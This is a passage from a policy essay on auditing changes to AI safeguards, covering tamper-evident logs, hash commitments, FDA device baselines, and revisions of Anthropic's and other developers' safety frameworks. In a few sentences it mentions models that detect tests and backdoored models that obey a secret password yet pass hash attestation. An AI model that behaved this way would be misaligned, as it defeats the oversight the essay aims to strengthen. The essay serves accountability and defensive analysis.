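*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that joins technical events, such as training runs and test results, with the decisions people made about them. The record includes each decision's owner, reason, scope and any conditions. Waivers, which allow exceptions to the normal controls, have their own type of entry. These may be the most important entries for cumulative erosion, because a manager who releases a model after it fails an anchored comparison is granting a waiver.

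An entry for a safeguard change could contain the following.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rules | Hashes of the model specification before and after the change |
| Model | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and safety filters |
| Test battery | Hashes of the prompts, scoring rules, judge model and run settings |
| Results | Scores compared with the original, the previous version and the best so far; hash of all responses |
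| Effect | Kinds of request that the model should now treat differently |
| Dates | When people approved the change and when it took effect |
| People | Who proposed it, who approved it and whether anyone objected |
| Reason | Why they made the change, and any waiver they granted |

Rules and models usually change on different days, so each change should have its own entry, with fields left blank where nothing changed. The results should also identify the exact version tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that for some dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives the highest score across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it doesn't provide a baseline for the released model.

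The scores, effect, dates and reason should be in plain text, because the public could learn nothing from a log containing only hashes. Other material is better kept outside the log, since nobody can delete an entry later. A test prompt about weapons, for example, can appear as a hash while a trusted auditor holds the text. For junior staff, the log could give a job title and a hash of the name.

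Valsorda warns that people can reverse a hash if the original is easy to guess. If a developer logs only the hash of a refusal count out of 100, anyone can hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match. Anyone with a staff list can recover a hashed name the same way. A developer can protect a one-off secret by adding a long random number to it before hashing.

### Committing to a secret test battery

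Random numbers also allow an auditor to prove that a test battery existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. The auditor writes the requests and scoring rules, picks a long random number r, and logs

c = H(r, battery)

Later, the auditor publishes the battery and r. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the result equals c, the battery is the one the auditor committed to. In that case, the auditor can't have dropped questions after seeing the answers or added new ones to embarrass a particular company. A developer that runs its own secret tests can use the same method to show that it didn't remove the questions its new model failed.

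The auditor can also reveal the battery in parts by building a Merkle tree from the questions, each with its own random number. For a battery of 500 requests, proving that a given request was in the original set takes at most nine hashes. Since each test of a closed model uses up its secret questions, an auditor could write ten sets at once, commit to them all, and use one each year. The auditor could then test later models on questions that nobody had seen, written at the same time and to the same standard as those given to the original. The sets could still differ in difficulty by chance, so the auditor should test the original model on all ten before the developer retires it, if the developer allows this without keeping the questions.

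Someone could cheat by committing to 20 test batteries and revealing only the most flattering one. Each commitment should name the model and release the battery is for, so that readers can ask about any that were never revealed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes questions about whether evaluators use cryptographic commitments and hashes of unpublished test plans, and how they handle unreported results.

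An auditor who loses the test battery or the random number can't complete the proof. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a refusal to reveal an embarrassing test, so the auditor should keep several backups of both.

### What website certificates have taught

The best-established logs of this kind record website certificates, the files that browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority (a company that issues these certificates), and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent ones. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack prompted the creation of public logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it.

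Certificate logging works because most browsers won't accept a certificate that the certification authority has left out of the logs. AI developers currently face no such penalty for leaving out a safeguard change.

Logging isn't enough if nobody reads the log, as Cloudflare found. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for its customers, but it didn't notice them for 18 months. Its system failed to raise alerts for IP addresses, its filters weren't good enough, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because there were too many to review.

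An AI developer's log would be much easier to read, with perhaps a few dozen entries a year. Judging what each entry means would be difficult, so its readers would need to know the subject and have time to compare each change with the original baseline.

Mistakes in a log are also permanent. In 2025, a software bug wrote incorrect data to two positions in a certificate log run by IPng, a small network operator. IPng retired the log and started a new one. A developer that enters a wrong score should correct it in a new entry and leave the old one visible.

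Logs don't last forever, but outsiders hold copies of their records. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026 and use a newer design. Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, reported that old certificate logs were available from the Internet Archive, and *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a monitoring company's 51-terabyte database of every certificate log's contents.

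A log of safeguard changes would be affordable to run and need not take much code to build. One modern certificate log costs about $10,000 a year, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, and a log of safeguard changes would be tiny by comparison. Valsorda added a log, privacy protection and witnesses to an existing service in fewer than 500 lines of code.

### What people can log about AI models

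Sigstore, a set of free tools for signing software, can also sign AI models. Google launched version 1.0 of the model-signing library in April 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, and how a public log called Rekor records the signature. In Red Hat's example, a small IBM model is signed, and a repeat check fails after one configuration file is deleted.

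Model signing covers files but doesn't yet provide a standard record of test results or rule changes. Red Hat notes that the manifest could hold such information, and Google lists model cards and evaluation results as future goals. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* explains that someone who took over Rekor could show different roots to different users unless outside witnesses signed them, so Google's claim that the public log makes split views impossible is too strong.

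Signing is most useful for open models, because anyone who downloads the files can check them. Someone who uses a closed model through an API receives only its answers, so they have no files to check.

Several proposals from 2026 would record more than files. The one by Ojewale and colleagues comes closest to covering safeguard changes, and they have built a small working version. The others mostly record how people or organisations use an AI system. Nakrani's software traces a decision back to its evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents receipts showing which policy a system applied to a request. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) logs the actions of AI agents and places hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes logging AI assessments of grant applications, along with proof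 of which model produced them.

| System | Model files | Test results | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificate logs | No | No | No |
| Sigstore model signing | Yes | Planned | No |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Hashes | Yes | Yes, with approvals and waivers |
| Nakrani | No | No | No |
| *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* | No | No | Only which policy applied |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | No | No | No |
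| *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* | Hashes | Individual assessments | No |

A developer could use the same tools to let others later check its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release. It would include the model's hash in the model's published name, log the complete test run, and deposit the weights with a third party until releasing them was no longer dangerous. Outsiders could then check the hash and repeat the tests. This would also preserve an original baseline that the developer couldn't quietly replace.

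No leading AI developer appears to keep a tamper-evident log of safeguard changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight kept changelogs, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety, and none tied its usage policy to a particular model version. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall didn't look for tamper-evident logs specifically, but a company that doesn't announce its safety changes is unlikely to be logging them publicly.

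### What a log cannot prove

If outsiders hold earlier roots, a log proves that nobody has since altered the recorded entries, but not that the entries were true. A developer can hash a false test result as easily as a real one, and Nakrani's software likewise relies on people to record events honestly. A false entry is still a risk for the person who makes it, because it stays on record with a date and a signature. An employee who leaks the real result years later can show who signed the false one and when.

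A log also can't prove that every change was entered. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals. The recorder protects only the events that reach it, and someone can keep an event from reaching it. A developer's log could likewise show no sign of tampering and still omit the update that weakened refusals to help with a coup.

Finally, the model in the log may not be the one that answers users. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gives outsiders a way to check this. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a version named by date, and the report doesn't link that version to either model. Even if it did, users would have to trust OpenAI about which model was running. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version it runs by a hash, so identifying versions this way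 is feasible, but users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

Making entries mandatory would reduce omissions. The browser rule is a good example to follow, because it relies on the people who use certificates instead of those who issue them. A government department that runs a model on its own computers could refuse to load any weights whose hash isn't in the log, and a cloud company could do the same for its customers. The check would happen automatically, just when a plotter needs the weakened model to work. But it wouldn't detect a false or vague entry, or a change to the system prompt or safety filters unless those had to be logged too. It would also have no effect on a model that the developer's leaders used privately.

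Outside test runs can check whether the log's entries are true. An auditor runs the committed battery on the public service and logs the results separately, so a score the developer had invented would conflict with the auditor's record. However, six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, and Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. Even with permission, an auditor sees only the version that the developer serves to auditors. The developer might recognise the auditor's account, the model might detect the test, and a version built for one government customer might never be available to outsiders.

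Hardware attestation can connect a result to a particular model. Some processors have a protected area that measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer. In the grant-evaluation design, an outsider can use that signature to check that the approved model and prompt were loaded, that the grant application was the one submitted, and that nobody edited the assessment afterwards. The same method could show that a logged safeguard score came from the logged weights and test battery. If the developer also served customers from such hardware, customers could check that their responses came from the same weights.

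This moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose keys and design have to be sound. It also only identifies the model, so a model trained to obey a secret password would pass as long as its hash was in the log. The developer could still run a different model on ordinary machines, where no signature is required.

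## Rules that require changes to be compared and disclosed

A log of safeguard changes helps only if someone is required to make the entries. Medical device makers in the United States already have to record every design change, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to compare each changed device with the last version it cleared. AI developers have newer and looser duties, and much of what they promise about changes comes from policies they wrote themselves and can rewrite.

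### The last version the regulator saw

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) before it sells a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it greatly alters what the device is for. For smaller changes, the maker keeps a written explanation on file of why no new 510(k) was needed.

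In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), FDA tells makers to compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, which it calls the "original device". Once the combined effect of the changes since that version is large enough, the maker should apply for clearance again. If makers compared each version only with the one before, they could make any number of small changes and never apply again.

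Suppose FDA clears a program that detects 95 of 100 strokes on brain scans, and its maker would consider three more missed strokes significant. (FDA sets no such number and asks for a judgment about risk.) If each update misses one more stroke than the last, no update is significantly worse than the one before it. But the third update misses three more strokes than the cleared version, so the maker has to apply again. The comparison is anchored to the cleared version, and the maker can't choose a new anchor without going back to the regulator.

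Other parts of the guidance would suit AI models too. A design change counts as one even if the maker calls it a bug fix, a patch or a "tweak". When a maker changes several things at once, it should assess them both separately and together, which might have exposed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, it needs a new 510(k) even when every routine test passes. If a test gives an unexpected result, the maker should reconsider an earlier decision not to submit one.

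A change that only returns the software to its cleared specification usually needs no application. An AI developer that withdrew a bad update would often not qualify for this exception, because no outsider had reviewed the previous version either.

When a maker does apply, FDA wants the new application to also describe any change since the last clearance that the first application would have covered, even if that change needed no approval. For example, the application should mention a reworded warning label but not a different resistor on a circuit board. FDA therefore eventually sees most of the changes. An AI developer could do something similar by including a list of every safeguard change since the last outside review with each major release.

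FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) applies the same comparison to materials, labels and hardware. Neither guidance document is binding, but the regulation they interpret is. The maker decides for itself whether a change is significant. It has to show its records to FDA investigators who ask for them, so they can check a decision that looks wrong. The public can't read those records, so patients and outside researchers mostly can't check these decisions.

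### How the device baseline moves

Each new clearance resets the comparison. If FDA clears the stroke program again when it spots 92 strokes, 92 becomes the baseline and the next application is due when the program falls to 89. After five such clearances the program could be spotting 80 strokes, even though its maker applied every time it should have. FDA might well refuse a device that kept getting worse, but the rule about which version to compare wouldn't prevent the decline. The same gradual decline can happen across drug trials.

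Applying for clearance can add another kind of drift. The maker compares its device with a "predicate", a device already on the market, which may have been cleared because it resembled an older one. These comparisons can form a chain going back to devices on sale before 28 May 1976. Even if each device closely resembles its predicate, the newest may have little in common with the oldest.

In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, which suits software that its maker retrains often. Changes within the plan need no new application. Under the same law, only the version that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate, the baseline against which another device is compared.

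Even with these gaps, device makers can't change their baseline until a regulator has examined the new version, a check that AI developers lack. Under Lonkar's scheme, an AI developer could replace the reference model at every release. A rule for AI could require the same review and add a second comparison with the first version ever reviewed, which would also catch losses spread over several reviews.

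### What the AI laws ask for

AI law mostly regulates safety frameworks, in which companies describe which dangerous capabilities they look for in their models and what protections they will apply when they find them. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on them.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, agree to include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why their framework changed. They send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but the public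 may see only a summary. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law.

These duties are useful, and a written justification is more than device makers have to publish. But they don't require a developer to compare a revised framework with its first version. A company could relax a commitment a little every year, justify each change on time, and never have to disclose the total change. The duties also apply to the framework, not to how a model answers. SB 53 calls for a report with each new or substantially modified model, but the developer doesn't have to compare that model with an original baseline.

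A company can also have more than one framework. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If an important promise appears only in the voluntary document, the company might be able to weaken it without being legally required to explain the change.

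### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the ninth version and took effect on 8 July. Five of the nine date from 2026. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

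Anthropic also keeps a better public record than most companies. It lists the versions with their dates, explains what changed, and for some versions provides a redline, a copy with every edit marked. But its rule for the changelog covers only differences from the previous version. It lists redlines for small revisions, such as 2.2 and 3.1, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two big rewrites. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere, whereas the entry for 3.4, a much smaller revision, lists five changes.

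The lack of a redline has an innocent explanation, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly useless. But without one, anyone who wants to know what happened to a promise made in 2023 has to trace it by hand. The table shows what happened to three commitments.

| Commitment | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping when protections aren't ready | Pause before the next capability level | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | No general promise; delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
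| Relaxing because of a competitor | Only in an extreme emergency, after consulting government | Possible if a competitor crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Some stronger protections promised only if competitors have them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Longest gap between full assessments | Three months | Six months | Risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic loosened its terms on competitors in both the 2024 and 2026 rewrites, but dropped its promise to pause only in 2026. Someone who read only the 2026 notes would learn that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but not that the exception for competitors had once been limited to a global emergency.

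In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that its new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. It had also failed to design one set of tests to show a required safety buffer, and the new policy dropped the fixed buffer. We know about these failures only because Anthropic published them. The company argued that the short interval had forced staff to rush and that no existing method could measure the buffer with confidence. Those arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But in both cases it relaxed a requirement after missing it, much as OpenAI may resolve a conflict between a model and its Model Spec by editing the Spec.

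One of the smallest edits matters more for concentration of power. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That argument makes sense for biological weapons but less for a coup, where a few people inside the company might be the whole threat.

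### What the 2026 rewrite removed and added

Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore kept some promises that apply whatever its competitors do and turned the others into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but won't follow alone.

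The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or a pause.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared the old and new texts. They found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place but had weakened its promises about the future, including one to defend its models' weights against theft by the most capable states. They were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied the details. An honest statement of what the company would do seemed better to them than a promise it was unlikely to keep.

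Williams and Freund also listed what Anthropic had added. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it went ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. But it sets the goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of a risk report is required only under narrow conditions. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

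Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened another. In April Anthropic gave the trustees power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The July version required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public risk report, but it also reduced the guaranteed readership of the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, but fewer employees can now notice if something is missing.

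Like the changelog, the risk reports let a reader follow each change but don't describe the total change since 2023. They must describe important changes in the company's protections since the previous report, and the table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on changes to the policy since the last report.

The roadmap has a better record of changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic completed the goal in October and then removed it from the roadmap, but the original text, target date and stated confidence are still online, so readers can check the result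 against what the company first promised. It would take little work to keep the same record for every commitment in the main policy.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but later paused anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy. This is evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders then have no earlier commitment against which to judge the decision.

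### One threshold, four revisions

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It has since revised the threshold's definition four times, though the subject has stayed the same.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split into two levels: doing the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Entry-level threshold removed; the remaining one is about fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
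| April 2026 | Doubling means the pace of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold, along with its duty to make a full written case that it had addressed the resulting risks. It had already published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not abandoned the subject.

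All three revisions in 2026 narrowed the threshold, each excluding some circumstances in which Anthropic might have had to declare it crossed. The company described the April change as a clarification, and in July it conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. The pattern isn't evidence that Anthropic planned to narrow the threshold, since a vague threshold has to be made more precise somehow.

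Anthropic still declared the threshold met after the revisions, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a safety report dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

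An outsider still using the March 2025 wording would ask when a Claude model first became able to do an entry-level researcher's job. Since February 2026, the policy has not required Anthropic to answer that question. A developer could fill this gap by assessing each new model under both the old and new definitions, just as it can score a model under an old specification.

Crossing the threshold also matters for internal safeguards. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. If this works, it could expose someone who trained the model to depart from the published rules without changing them. But Anthropic will own the logs, so its leaders might be able to alter them unless outsiders hold fingerprints of earlier entries. Anthropic also recommends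 industry-wide controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around a company's usage rules, though it doesn't promise to adopt them if other companies don't.

### Harmless compared with what?

Frameworks also differ in the baseline they measure risk against. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work by Alaga and Chen, describes several possible baselines: what people can do unaided, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

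*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice of baseline to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently state which they use. It also warns that with a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

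Suppose a group trying to build a weapon has a 2% chance of success without modern AI, and each of ten releases by various companies raises that chance by half a percentage point. Each company accepts an increase of up to one point.

| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the best model available | Increase over the pre-AI world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 (accepted) | 0.5 (accepted) |
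| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 (accepted) | 1.0 (accepted) |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 (accepted) | 1.5 (rejected) |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 (accepted) | 5.0 (rejected) |

The steps add up as they do in the erosion of refusals, except that different developers can take them. A new company could then release an equally dangerous eleventh model and report zero added risk. The company's first model would also be a poor original baseline, because the danger had already grown before that model existed. For this kind of risk, the baseline has to be a fixed date or level of technology outside the company.

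A company deciding whether to release a model should know if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one, because withholding another may then achieve little. Only a post-AI baseline can show this, so it makes sense to report risk against both pre-AI and post-AI baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

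Anthropic's policy partly does this. Its risk reports must estimate the risk that remains after its protections, regardless of what other companies are doing. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trustees must both approve the report. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. The threshold for AI research has become less fixed. In February it referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, but by July it referred partly to the pace the company would expect without much help from AI, which is a matter of judgment.

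### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

Some companies reserve the right to relax their protections if a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks.

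| Company | First framework | By October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No provision (2023) | May adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones |
| Google DeepMind | No provision (2024) | May adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind changed its wording to say that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did the same. It removed that sentence in September but kept narrower versions of the idea. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, but they don't specify what these comparisons would allow them to relax.

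The argument for these clauses is that strict filters on one company's model may prevent little harm if a weapons builder can use a competitor's unguarded model instead. The filters may also have serious drawbacks and put the more careful company at a disadvantage. To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

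The facts are hard to confirm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it still hadn't determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some protections secret. Williams and colleagues also doubt that overall risk would stay the same even if the facts were right, because criminals may not know about the weaker model, may find it hard to switch, or may gain from using two models together.

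The argument mostly fails for accidents, because a competitor's lack of safeguards doesn't protect a company's own users. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each, and an unguarded version gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. If one company has no safeguard, about 1,000 people receive such advice. If the other removes its safeguard to match, the total rises to about 2,000.

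Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then fall. One careless company could trigger a rapid retreat by all the others, or each company could make small concessions that seem defensible compared with what its competitors had just done but add up to a large change. No single company's changelog would show this second kind of decline, which accumulates across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits the fall, but the least careful developer determines how low that limit goes.

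European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its precautions because another airline had caused more deaths. AI law is less settled. They think the EU code appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when setting security against theft, but find it unclear whether the same applies to safeguards against harmful behaviour.

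Anthropic's 2026 policy also uses comparisons with competitors to raise standards. The company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that its most capable models are safe. If all its competitors have strong protections, it will match them, and it will make a significant effort to copy a better safeguard that costs about the same.

But the rewrite changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. Under the earlier policy, it kept strong protections unless it had a reason to lower them, so the default was caution. Now its promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about competitors. Without that evidence it can continue, though it may still choose to pause. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen.

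Relaxing a safeguard could also have legal consequences. A company that recognised a danger, protected against it and later removed the protection would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, and its own changelog might be used as evidence. That gives companies a reason to keep safeguards but also a reason to write vague changelogs, so the law would have to specify what each entry must contain.

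A competitor's weaker safeguards are a particularly poor reason for a developer to let its model help with seizing power. A ministry or an army that has built its work around one company's model can't quickly replace it, so that model's refusals would be just as useful even if another company were willing to help. Developers could therefore exclude these refusals from every clause that allows them to lower their safeguards to match a competitor's.
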